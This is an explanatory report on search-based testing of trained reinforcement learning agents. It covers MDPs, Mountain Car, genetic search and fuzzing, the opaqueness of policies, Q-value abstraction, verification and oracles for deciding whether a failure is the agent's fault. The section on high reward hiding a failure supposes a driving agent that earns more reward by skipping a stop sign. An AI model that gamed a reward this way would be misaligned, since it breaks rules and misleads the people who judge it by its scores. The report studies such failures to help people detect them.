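# Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning Agents: Search Methods, Coverage Criteria and Opaqueness

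## What a learned policy is and how search tests it

Search-based testing of reinforcement learning agents is a family of methods for finding situations in which a trained agent fails. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, usually a simulator, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour over many attempts until the rewards are high. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the agent observes. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can find its weaknesses by reading the weights, so testers run the agent and look for failures. They can choose test situations at random or with search-based methods, which use the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. Software engineers have applied this idea to ordinary programs since at least the 1990s.

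### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) write it as a tuple $(S, s_0, A, P, R)$. $S$ is the set of states, $s_0$ the initial state and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

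Mountain Car, a small benchmark from a 1990 PhD thesis, will serve as the running example. A car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach a flag on the right-hand one, with an engine too weak to drive straight up. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* (Gymnasium is a widely used library of practice environments) a state is two numbers, the car's position $x$, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity $v$, between −0.07 and 0.07. There are three actions: accelerate left (0), coast (1), accelerate right (2). Each step follows

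$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.$$

A car at rest at $x = -0.5$ that accelerates right gains a velocity of about 0.0008 and moves to −0.4992 in one step. Further up, between positions of roughly −0.39 and 0.39, the gravity term is larger than the engine's 0.001, so a car without momentum rolls back. It first has to reverse up the left slope to build enough speed to climb the hill.

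Every transition probability here is 0 or 1, so the only randomness is in the starting position, which the environment draws uniformly between −0.6 and −0.4. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the run stops when the car passes $x = 0.5$ or after 200 steps.

An episode is one such run, from the starting state to an end state or the time limit. Its trace records the starting state, then the action, reward and next state for each step. An action trace contains only the actions, $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ for an episode of $n$ steps. Replaying an action trace from the same starting state reproduces the full trace in Mountain Car, but may not in an environment with random transitions.

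The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is −120 if the car takes 120 steps to arrive and −200 if it never arrives.

A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions. A decent hand-written policy for Mountain Car is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy gives a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent samples.

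### How training produces a policy

Most training methods revolve around an estimate of how good an action is. The Q-value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q^*(s',a')\big].$$

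The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. In Mountain Car with $\gamma = 1$, $q^*$ is minus the number of steps left to the flag. If the three actions in some state have values of −96, −95 and −93, the agent should choose the last, which is to accelerate right.

Early algorithms kept these values in a table with an entry for every state and action. A table doesn't work when the state is a camera image or the action is a steering angle, so deep reinforcement learning replaces it with a neural network. In rough outline, an agent training a deep Q-network plays episodes, mostly taking the action with the highest current Q-value but sometimes trying a random one in case it is better. After each step, the training algorithm compares the network's estimate with the reward received plus the estimate for the next state, and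 adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Other algorithms, of which PPO is the best known, adjust the action probabilities directly. SAC and TQC, which trained several of the agents in later sections, learn both a policy and values.

Developers usually vary the starting conditions during training so that the agent does not memorise one track or one car park. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained a simulated driver for 11,274 episodes, until it had succeeded in all of the last hundred. The driver still needed testing after that, because a hundred random tracks are a tiny sample of the tracks the simulator can build.

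The network can be large for its task. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) tests a Mountain Car agent that has about 134,000 trainable weights but only has to turn two numbers into one of three actions.

### Testing as search

According to *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), random test generation works for simple programs in ordinary software but typically leaves much of a complicated program untested. Search-based testing treats test generation as an optimisation problem. The tester defines a space of possible tests and a fitness function that scores them. The search then runs some tests, scores them and varies the promising ones to create new tests, repeating the process until the testing budget runs out.

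The search depends heavily on how inputs are scored. Suppose a piece of code executes only when $x \ge 100$. Inputs of 42 and 99 both miss it, but 99 is much closer. The usual measure of closeness is branch distance, which *Search-Based Fuzzing For RESTful APIs That Use MongoDB* (2025) gives as $100 - 42 + K$ for the input 42, where $K$ is a positive constant. If the score recorded only whether the code was reached, both inputs would score the same, and the search could not favor 99. The tutorial *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021) therefore advises against fitness functions that return true or false, and prefers ones that give a distance to the goal.

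The same scheme applies to agents, with an episode in place of a program run. An oracle determines from the episode's trace whether the test passed. For Mountain Car, Kang and colleagues count a failure when the car has not passed position 0.5 within 200 steps, though what should count as a failure is less obvious in other tasks. Because the oracle's result is only true or false, a search needs a more gradual measure to guide it, such as the number of steps. A start from which the car takes 190 steps is a better place to look for failures than one from which it takes 110.

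Many methods use the return to guide the search, but this can work poorly. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that a well-trained agent earns high rewards almost everywhere under normal conditions, so the return varies too little to give the search much direction.

The search procedures themselves are mostly generic, and five of them recur.

Depth-first search follows one line of choices until it hits a dead end, then backs up to the most recent point with an untried choice. It needs no fitness score. Tappler and colleagues used it to find a sequence of button presses that finishes a Super Mario Bros. level. The search backed up whenever Mario reached an unsafe state.

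Hill climbing starts from one test, tries small changes to it, moves to the best of the resulting neighbours and repeats. It stops when no neighbour scores better than the current test, which may still score far below the best test in the space.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of tests. It picks parents, favouring the fitter ones (selection), joins part of one parent to part of another (crossover), and makes small random changes (mutation). In a parking task, crossover might combine the target spot from one test with the car's heading and the parked cars from another. Working with a population makes the search less likely to get stuck where a hill climber would.

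Fuzzing generates many tests by randomly altering earlier ones, and often keeps those that produce something new. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) keeps an altered starting state if it lowers the agent's return or leads to an unfamiliar sequence of states. Researchers use the term loosely. Tappler and colleagues call their genetic algorithm a fuzzing method, and Kang and colleagues classify another genetic search as fuzzing.

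Random testing draws tests without using feedback from earlier ones. How strong a baseline it is depends on how rare failures are and how long an episode takes. The agents that Kang and colleagues tested failed on 1.1% of random configurations in Mountain Car and 7.2% in CARLA, a driving simulator. In twelve hours, random testing ran about 627,000 tests in Mountain Car, or fourteen a second, and about 2,400 in CARLA, or one every eighteen seconds. When episodes take almost no time, a method that spends time choosing each test can easily find fewer failures than random testing, which runs more tests. The case for search is strongest when the simulator is slow and the agent seldom fails.

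In this report, the trained agent is what is being tested, and the search used to test it need not involve any learning. Reinforcement learning is also used to train agents that test other software, and the similar names cause confusion. Those agents are rewarded for exposing faults in the software they test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) covers agents that learn to generate tests for compilers, cyber-physical systems and driving software, and *RESTOR* (2026) trains a model to write the pass-or-fail checks for web interfaces.

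### What a search can vary

A test of a program is an input, but a test of an agent could be one of several things, and the choice affects how to interpret any failure the search finds.

#### The actions leading to a state

The tester can script the opening of an episode and then hand control to the policy. In Mountain Car, for example, the tester might accelerate left for the first thirty steps. In Super Mario Bros., Tappler and colleagues replay an action trace that brings Mario close to danger, then give the agent control for the next 40 steps and check whether it survives. This lets the tester check situations that the agent might never reach by itself. Tappler and colleagues hold that a safe agent should not violate safety in any situation, but a developer who knows that the policy never reaches a situation may care less about a failure there.

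#### Whole episodes

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, evolve complete sequences of states and actions. Their crossover cuts two recorded episodes at states that look alike to the agent and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. Their mutation slightly changes one state in the middle of an episode, such as the angle of a pole the agent is balancing, and runs the episode on from there.

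Splicing takes little compute because it needs no simulation. But a spliced episode may be impossible, because the physics may not allow the join or the agent may not take the recorded actions. The final candidates therefore have to be run in the simulator, and only those that the agent can carry out count.

#### The environment configuration

In the most common approach, the search changes only the settings that fix how an episode starts, and the agent does the rest. Pang and colleagues chose this approach because altering a driving scene halfway through breaks the continuity between camera frames, and a failure after such a jump may be irrelevant to real driving.

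The spaces differ greatly in size. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the search could vary one number in Mountain Car (the starting position), 15 in a walking task and 63 in CARLA. A tester could cover a single number with a fine grid, so a search method's success on Mountain Car is weak evidence that it will work in CARLA.

A configuration also has to be solvable, or failing it doesn't reveal a fault in the agent. Biagiola and Tonella rule out parking tests in which another car already occupies the target spot. A short list of rules would not cover every impossible configuration in CARLA, so Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second, independently trained agent completes the same test.

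#### Random disturbances during the run

Many environments are also random after the start, for example because of sensor noise or other road users. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a pair $(s_0, \text{key})$, where the key fixes all the simulator's pseudo-random draws so that tests are repeatable. The same definition also lets a tester search over keys, keeping $s_0$ fixed while varying the random events that follow. In standard Mountain Car, changing the key this way has no effect unless the tester adds noise, because nothing is random after the start.

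Random disturbance is a poor way to make a good agent fail, at least in driving. Pang and colleagues took 1,000 ten-second runs of a CARLA agent, each 100 frames long, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. With one overridden frame per run, there were no collisions. With ten, 2.3% of runs ended in a collision, and with half of all frames overridden, only 11.5% did. Because the car usually recovered, a search over disturbances has to find the particular combination and timing that the agent cannot recover from.

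### The environments

Ten environments come up repeatedly in this literature. Most give the agent a short list of numbers as input, but the DonkeyCar agent and the CARLA agents of Pang and colleagues use camera images.

- Super Mario Bros.: the Nintendo platform game, in which the agent runs and jumps towards the right-hand end of a level.
- Cart-Pole: a cart moves left or right on a short track to keep a pole balanced on top of it.
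- Mountain Car: the underpowered car in the valley.
- Lunar Lander: a spacecraft switches its engines on and off to come down safely on a pad, which Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* always places at coordinates (0, 0).
- BipedalWalker: a two-legged robot crosses uneven ground, earning reward for moving forward and losing 100 points if it falls, under the scoring in Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*.
- Humanoid: a three-dimensional robot with a torso, arms and legs has to walk as fast as it can without falling over.
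- Parking: a car has to stop in one particular spot out of twenty, facing the right way, without hitting the parked cars.
- DonkeyCar: a simulated car drives along a track whose bends and straights are the environment configuration.
- ACAS Xu: a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The version that Pang and colleagues tested consists of 45 neural networks which learned from labelled examples, so it is not a reinforcement learning agent, although it solves the same kind of decision problem.
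- CARLA: a detailed simulator of city driving, with traffic and changeable weather.

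## Opaqueness: what cannot be read from a trained policy

A trained policy is opaque when someone who has all of its weights still has to run it to find out where it fails. Anyone with the weights can compute the agent's action in a given state with some multiplication and addition, but nobody can tell by inspecting them whether a claim about many states is true, for example that the agent recovers whenever its speed is below some value. Tappler and colleagues name opaqueness as one of the main reasons why deep agents are hard to test, along with randomness in the agent and the environment.

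People also call an agent opaque when they have no access to its network. A company that buys a driving agent may get a program that only returns actions. *Learning from the Test* (2026) presents a testing method for such proprietary agents and assumes that the tester sees only the states, actions and rewards during test runs. The supplier could remove this obstacle by handing over the network.

Lacking a requirement to test against is a separate problem from opaqueness. A payroll program comes with rules about what it should output, but an agent often comes with only a reward function, which doesn't specify the right action in a given state. Zhang, Song and colleagues propose a way to judge an agent's behaviour without such rules in *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*. They use Lyapunov stability theory, which control engineers use to show that a system settles near its target.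 Often a developer can simply write a requirement, such as "the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre". But neither a written requirement nor a copy of the network makes the weights easier to understand.

### What the tester can see

Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. White-box testing uses the network's internals and its training data, and black-box testing uses neither. Data-box testing uses only the training data, which for an agent means episodes it played while learning. They argue that testers often have this data even when they can't see inside the agent.

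The labels "data-box" and "black-box" are used loosely, so it is safer to check exactly what a method needs from the agent. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe their method as data-box, but it needs the agent's Q-value for every action, which a supplier who exposes only the chosen action would not provide. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) describes a monitor as black-box even though it also reads Q-values, while the agent is running.

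### Why unreadable weights make test design harder

Even when the tester has full access, it matters that the weights are unreadable. The argument for this starts with how people choose tests for ordinary programs.

Nobody can test every input, so each test has to stand for a group of inputs that the program treats alike. Say a program brakes whenever the gap to the next car is under 30 metres. Gaps of 5 and 20 metres take one path through the code, and gaps of 50 and 80 take the other. A tester picks one or two inputs from each group and adds some at the border, such as 29 and 30 metres, because programmers often get borders wrong. The tester can read these groups from the code, since each branch splits the inputs.

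Many neural networks have something similar to such branches. They consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. States that set the same units to zero form a region, and within each region the network is a linear function. So a tester might hope to use regions in place of branches.

There are too many regions to read one by one. Mountain Car has two inputs, position and velocity, and each unit in the first layer divides the plane of their values along a straight line. Since $n$ lines can cut a plane into as many as $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ pieces, a first layer of 256 units can produce up to 32,897 regions. Later layers can divide these further, although the agent has only three actions. With more inputs, the possible number of regions grows much faster as units are added.

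The regions also don't match behaviour. Thousands of neighbouring regions may lead to the same action, while inside a single region the scores of two actions can cross, so the action changes where there is no border. Neuron coverage, which counts the units that a set of tests activates, has the same weakness. On this argument, testers have to infer the groups from what the agent does.

### A network with full access, and a policy anyone can read

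Kang and colleagues tested a Mountain Car agent that failed from 1.1% of random starts. A tester given all 134,000 of the agent's weights could map the action it takes at every position and velocity, its only two inputs. The map would not show which starts fail, because that depends on up to 200 actions in a row and on the physics between them.

The tester still has to run the agent. At the speed Kang and colleagues reached, running it from 10,000 evenly spaced starting positions would take about twelve minutes and would show where the failures lie. Full access to the weights adds very little here, because the test doesn't require inspecting them.

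Even if a policy is readable, its failures may be hard to spot by reading it. For example, one Mountain Car policy coasts when the car is moving left and otherwise accelerates right. Starting at rest from $x = -0.6$, the car swings right, rolls back, and then reaches the flag after about 130 steps. From $x = -0.5$, the first swing is smaller, so the car needs two extra swings and arrives after about 208 steps, over the 200-step limit.

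This policy is fully readable, but you can't see the failure without running it or working through the physics. So opaqueness explains only part of why agents are hard to test. The rest of the difficulty comes from consequences that build up over many steps, and it would remain even if a readable table replaced the network.

### Grouping states by their Q-values

The claim that a network supplies no useful groups faces an obvious objection, at least for agents that compute Q-values. If two states have nearly the same Q-value for every action, the agent will probably treat them alike. Zolfagharian and colleagues sort the Q-values into buckets of width $d$ and number the buckets by

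$$b(s,a) = \lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Two states belong to the same group, called an abstract state, when their bucket numbers agree for every action.

Suppose $d = 1$, and that in some Mountain Car state the Q-values for left, coast and right are −95.4, −94.2 and −92.7. They round up to −95, −94 and −92. A state with values of −95.9, −94.8 and −92.1 gives the same three numbers, so it joins the group. A state with −95.4, −94.2 and −93.1 does not join, although its Q-values are closer to those of the original state.

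With $d = 10$ all three states fall into one group, because every value divided by ten rounds up to −9. A state with values of −91, −94 and −95 also falls into this group, although the agent would accelerate left there instead of right. Zolfagharian and colleagues write that the agent picks the same action throughout a group, but no bucket width guarantees this, because the values of the two best actions can always fall into the same bucket.

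To see whether the groups were useful, they trained a random forest classifier, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to predict whether episodes of Cart-Pole and Mountain Car failed. A failure meant that the cart left the track or that the car went over the left edge of the valley. For each episode, the classifier received an unordered list of the groups that occurred in it. The recorded episodes contained about 250,000 distinct states in Cart-Pole and 270,000 in Mountain Car.

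| Bucket width $d$ | Cart-Pole: abstract states | Cart-Pole: accuracy | Mountain Car: abstract states | Mountain Car: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% | 256,826 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% | 160,142 | 88% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% | 59,169 | 99% |
| 10 | 48 | 79% | 10,108 | 99% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% | 890 | 99% |
| 500 | – | – | 93 | 99% |
| 10,000 | – | – | 9 | 93% |

About 65% of the Cart-Pole episodes and 80% of the Mountain Car episodes did not fail, so a classifier that always predicted "no failure" would reach about those accuracies. Against that baseline, the groups were useless with the narrowest buckets. Almost every state had its own group, so the classifier had nothing to generalise from. Very wide buckets merged states that should have stayed separate. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose $d = 1$ for Cart-Pole and $d = 500$ for Mountain Car.

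Mountain Car gives a reward of −1 per step for at most 200 steps, so accurate Q-values should nearly all fall into one bucket of width 500. The 93 groups found for this task suggest that many of the network's Q-values were far outside the range of returns that the task allows. The groups still predicted failures very well, so they can be useful even when the Q-values are wrong. But they are based on the network's estimates, so two states in the same group may not be equally dangerous.

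I think the objection partly succeeds.

Testers can use Q-values to form usable groups of states, but they can't read those groups from the weights. Zolfagharian and colleagues needed recorded episodes, labels for the failures, and a search for a good bucket width. An agent trained with PPO has no Q-value for each action, so the method doesn't apply to it directly.

### Rules learned from failing episodes

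Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried to describe failures as rules a developer could read. They trained a decision tree to distinguish failing episodes found by their genetic search from an equal number of successful episodes from random runs, based on which abstract states occurred in each episode. Each path through the tree is a rule. In Cart-Pole, the rules had a median precision of 98.75% (the share of flagged episodes that failed) and a recall of 98.9% (the share of failures they flagged). In Mountain Car, the figures were 96.25% and 93%.

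One Cart-Pole rule predicts a failure if abstract states 12 and 23 occur in an episode and abstract state 5 does not. To interpret it, Zolfagharian and colleagues looked up the typical cart positions and pole angles in each of these states. In states 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right end of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the agent has to push right to keep the pole up, which takes the cart off the track. In state 5, the cart is further from the end and the pole is nearly upright, so the agent still has room to recover.

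The tree is readable, and a developer could use it to decide what to retrain. However, the accuracy figures come from data in which half the episodes failed. If only 1% of episodes failed, the same error rates would give a precision of about 44%, so most alarms would be false. The failing episodes came from a genetic search and the successful ones from random runs, so the tree may also have partly learned to tell the two sources apart.

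A tester also needs many failures before learning any rules, and the rules cover only the kinds of failure that the search has already found. Zolfagharian and colleagues say that the rules are not enough to judge the risk of deploying an agent.

### Testing where the decision matters

Another approach uses the environment to guide testing and does not look inside the network. In most states of most tasks, a poor action does little harm. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) therefore test the agent in the states where its choice of action affects safety most. Their method requires a model of the environment as an MDP with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities.

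From this model they compute two numbers for each state. The optimistic estimate is the probability of staying safe if the agent makes the best possible choice everywhere its choice is still unknown. The pessimistic estimate assumes the worst possible choices. The importance of a state is the largest difference that an action there can make to the optimistic estimate:

$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'} \big( e_{opt}(s,a) - e_{opt}(s,a') \big).$$

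Suppose an agent stands next to a pool of lava. If it turns away, it can still stay safe with probability 1, but if it steps forward, that probability is at most 0.6. The state's rank is the difference, 0.4. In the middle of an empty room, every action leaves the probability at 1, so the rank is 0 and there is no reason to test the agent there.

The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Rank all states, and ask the policy for its action in the highest-ranked ones.
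2. Delete the actions that the policy did not choose from the model.
3. Recompute both estimates, which move closer together as fewer choices remain open.
4. Mark a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate meets the required probability, and as failing if even its optimistic estimate falls short.

If the model is correct, a safe verdict proves that the agent is safe, because the verdict holds even if the agent takes the worst possible action in every untested state.

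A small grid world with lava and slippery tiles had 196 states. The algorithm classified 145 as safe and 51 as failing after querying the policy for only 33 actions. When Pranger and colleagues kept the model but chose the states at random, they had to query nearly every state. A table of 196 actions is short enough to read, but a reader would still have to work out where the slippery tiles might take the agent several steps later.

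They also checked drone controllers in a model with 25,517 states. The controllers were designed to be safe, but the one for the strongest wind was unsafe in 775 states from which safe flight was possible. For an Atari skiing game with about 2.2 million states, they grouped similar important states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the result was no longer a proof, because an untested state in a group that passed may still fail.

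These results show that a tester can learn a lot about a policy without understanding its network. However, they depend on a model of the environment, which a tester can write for a grid world but not for CARLA's traffic and camera images.

### Comparing agents through learned models

When nobody has written a model of the environment, it may be possible to learn one. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) describes CASTLE, a method that learns a model from recorded episodes. CASTLE clusters the observed states and replaces each recorded state with the label of its cluster. An automata-learning algorithm then arranges the recordings into a tree and merges nodes whose continuations look statistically similar. This produces a small MDP with estimated transition probabilities. CASTLE improves the model by computing a policy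 from it, running that policy in the real environment and adding the new episodes to the data.

Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, reports that for Mountain Car the method reduced about 300,000 observed states to a model with 363 states. A policy computed from this model earned an average reward of −136, compared with −110 for the agent that supplied the recordings, so the model loses some detail but keeps enough for the policy to get the car up the hill.

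Such models make it possible to compare two agents in the same situations. *Differential Safety Testing of Deep RL Agents Enabled by Automata Learning* (Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) takes up this idea, and Muškardin gives a detailed experiment. The comparison helps when there is no clear standard for an acceptable failure rate. From some states every agent will crash, so a crash alone doesn't prove that the agent is at fault. But an agent is probably at fault if it crashes much more often than another agent starting from the same cluster of states.

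Muškardin picked ten important clusters per task, favouring those with frequent visits from the agent and a large gap between the best and worst Q-values. In each run, a policy computed from the learned model steered to a cluster, and then one of the two agents took over until the episode ended. The agents alternated between runs, for at most 8,000 runs per cluster.

In Lunar Lander, the two agents had almost the same average reward, 280 for the one trained with a deep Q-network (DQN) and 283 for the one trained with PPO. But their failure rates differed significantly in eight of the ten clusters, with the PPO agent worse in all eight. In Cart-Pole, both agents had a perfect score of 200, but their failure rates differed in six clusters, with the DQN agent worse in all six.

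Muškardin's procedure repeats the significance test as runs accumulate and stops as soon as the result is significant, which produces false positives much more often than the nominal 5%. But chance differences would not usually all point the same way, so the finding that average reward can hide differences in safety looks sound, though the exact number of clusters may not be.

### Formal verification

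Verification tools are the most serious challenge to the argument from opaqueness because they work directly on the weights. A computer can process tens of thousands of regions, which is too many for a person to read. A test checks one input, while verification proves a property for every input in a region (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026).

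*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The tester defines a small range around the sensor readings and asks whether any reading in that range makes the network choose "forward". An exact solver either finds such a reading or proves that there is none.

Faster tools calculate bounds on the network's outputs, but the bounds can be too loose. Suppose two units both output the same number $x$, between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that tracks each unit's range separately calculates a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the range of $x$ in half narrows this to −0.5 to 0.5, and further splits narrow it more. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially.

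The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how many non-linear units it has, how wide the input region is and how tight the bounds are, so as of 2026 no single number of weights marks the limit of these tools. A large network may be manageable over a tiny region while a smaller one is not over the whole state space. In 2022 Tappler and colleagues wrote that verification could not yet handle networks of industrial size. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scalability as a challenge, along with the narrow range of properties that tools can express. Some newer methods scale better by bounding the probability of an unsafe action instead of ruling it out.

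For agents, time is at least as big an obstacle as size. Most of the tools that Marzari and colleagues list check one decision at a time. They would find no fault in the two-line Mountain Car policy, because none of its individual actions is unsafe. Proving that the car arrives within 200 steps requires tracking a set of possible states through the policy and the physics, and the bounds get looser with every step. It also requires equations for the environment. Mountain Car has two short ones, but most realistic simulators have nothing as simple.

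## What counts as a failure of the policy

Testers have to state what an agent must not do before they run it or verify its network. Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a functional failure, the episode breaks a stated requirement, such as when a car hits an obstacle. In a reward failure, the episode's total reward does not exceed a chosen threshold $\tau$.

### High reward can hide a failure

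Either kind can occur without the other. A car that earns reward for driving above 60 miles per hour and loses reward for driving below that speed has a reward failure if it drives at 25, even if it hits nothing.

The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose a driving agent gets 100 points for arriving and loses one point per second. The trip takes 60 seconds if the car stops at a stop sign and 55 if it doesn't, so the agent earns 40 points for stopping and 45 for skipping the sign. With a three-point penalty for skipping it, the agent would still earn 42, so a search for low returns would favour the trips on which the car obeys the law. A ten-point penalty would make stopping worthwhile, but an agent that skipped the sign would still earn 35 and exceed a failure threshold of 30.

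Published failure conditions often mix the two kinds and differ between papers, so a failure rate means little without its failure condition. In Mountain Car, Kang and colleagues set a 200-step limit, which is almost the same as a reward threshold of −200. Zolfagharian and colleagues count only cars that go over the left edge of the valley as failures, so an agent could do perfectly by one standard and badly by the other. In CARLA, Kang and colleagues count both collisions and late arrivals. In BipedalWalker, they count only falls within 300 steps, so a robot that stood still would pass.

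### Faults in the training code

A mistake in the program that trains an agent is different from a failure of the resulting policy. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) identifies 11 types of such mistakes from 761 issues and presents a tool that looks for them in the source code. *muPRL* (2024) focuses on mistakes developers make when they use a reliable library instead of writing the algorithm themselves.

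Faulty training code can still produce a good policy. For *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) deliberately corrupted the data passing between a simulator and the training program. They replaced observations with old ones, set rewards to zero or inserted false episode ends, changing anywhere from one value to all of them. In 728 of the corrupted runs, the learning curve looked normal by two different checks. When they ran the final policies from those runs in a clean simulator, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below policies from uncorrupted runs. Testing the policy would therefore rarely have revealed the fault, at least on these four simulated control tasks, which give frequent rewards. Comparing the simulator's record of each step with the trainer's revealed the fault every time they tried it.

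The reward log can also make a bad policy look perfect. When Gou and Lu zeroed every reward in Pendulum, a task in which the agent swings a rod upright, the log showed a return of 0, the best possible score. The policies' actual returns were between −1,196 and −1,639.

Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that an agent can still fail after developers have fixed the source code, because training yields an imperfect policy and the environment is random.

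### Tests that no policy could pass

Suppose a car starts a test at 20 metres per second and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. It needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. Every policy crashes if a wall blocks the whole road 15 metres ahead, but a crash is the policy's fault if the wall is 40 metres ahead. An oracle that only detects collisions counts both crashes as failures.

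Search can make this problem worse, because impossible tests always fail and a search that rewards failure will tend to collect them. Such tests are not rare. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) took Lunar Lander states from which their agent crashed, looked for safe landings from them, and found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable.

They give a precise condition for blaming the policy. Let $P(\pi,s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from state $s$, and $P^*(s)$ the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from there. The policy is at fault if

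$$P(\pi,s) > P^*(s).$$

If ice makes a crash unavoidable in 10% of runs and the agent crashes in 30%, the agent is at fault, even though it could not have avoided some of those crashes. When nothing is random, the policy is at fault if it fails and some other policy succeeds from the same starting state.

Testers often apply the simpler condition to random environments too, by fixing the simulator's random draws. This is much faster, but bad luck can then be mistaken for a fault in the agent. Suppose the left lane carries a 1% risk of a crash and the right lane 20%. The agent sensibly chooses the left lane, but under the fixed draws a lorry swerves and hits the agent. A policy that chose the right lane would have avoided a crash, so the crash counts as the agent's fault under this condition.

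Hidden information causes a similar problem. Suppose an obstacle around a blind corner is on the left in one test and on the right in another. Each test is passable on its own, but no policy can reliably pass both if it receives the same observations in each.

In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) apply the idea to single actions. They call a state safe if a safe policy exists from it, and define a fault as an action that leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. In the braking example, the fault is the action that lets the remaining distance drop below the distance the agent needs to stop. The boundary states described in the next section lie just before such an action.

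According to *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), deciding whether a policy could have done better from a given state is generally as hard as finding the best plan from that state. Practical checks therefore confirm that some tests are solvable and leave the rest undecided.

### Checking against a stronger policy

Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second agent passes the same test. For each environment, they chose the policy with the lowest failure rate on random tests as the second agent.

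| Environment | Tested agent | Its failure rate | Second policy | Its failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | DQN | 1.1% | PPO | 0% |
| BipedalWalker | TQC | 1.6% | SAC | 0% |
| CARLA | Roach | 7.2% | CaRL | 2.5% |

A pass by the second policy proves that the test is solvable if the simulator is deterministic, but in a random simulator the second policy may just have been lucky. The proof is also less relevant if the second policy has better sensors, because the tested agent may have lacked the information it needed.

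The more serious drawback is that the check discards solvable tests that both policies fail. In CARLA, if CaRL failed only on tests that Roach also failed, the check would discard 2.5 of every 7.2 failures, about a third. Random testing suggests a smaller loss, since the failures that remained after the check still made up 6.6% of all tests. But a search concentrates on hard tests, where the second policy probably fails more often than on random ones. The discarded failures may also be the most important, because two policies trained in the same simulator can share a weakness.

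### Retraining on the failures

Biagiola and Tonella resumed training their parking, walking and driving agents on the configurations that had made them fail, without using a second agent. In every case the agent learned to complete the episodes, which shows that a successful sequence of actions existed.

This can show that a test is solvable even when every available policy fails it. However, a failure would prove little, because the agent might have succeeded with more training or a different algorithm. Retraining also takes time and requires access to the agent's weights. The walking and driving simulators are not deterministic, so a success can again be due to luck. Biagiola and Tonella addressed this problem when counting failures by running each configuration ten times and requiring more than five failures. A solvability check in a non-deterministic simulator also needs repeated runs.

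Their perfect result is also partly due to the tests they allowed. They let the walking robot's joint positions and speeds differ from the standard start by at most 0.03, excluded turns sharper than 170 degrees from the driving tracks, and kept the parking agent's starting position away from the parked cars. These limits make unsolvable tests unlikely but also exclude some solvable ones, such as a start close to parked cars from which a skilled driver could still get out.

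### Choosing tests with a set of policies

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, a method that runs every candidate test on a whole set of policies. It keeps a test only if at least one of them passes, and prefers tests that many of them fail. For $m$ policies, the difficulty of a test $x$ is

$$\text{difficulty}(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{number of policies that fail } x}{m} & \text{if at least one passes,} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if all fail.} \end{cases}$$

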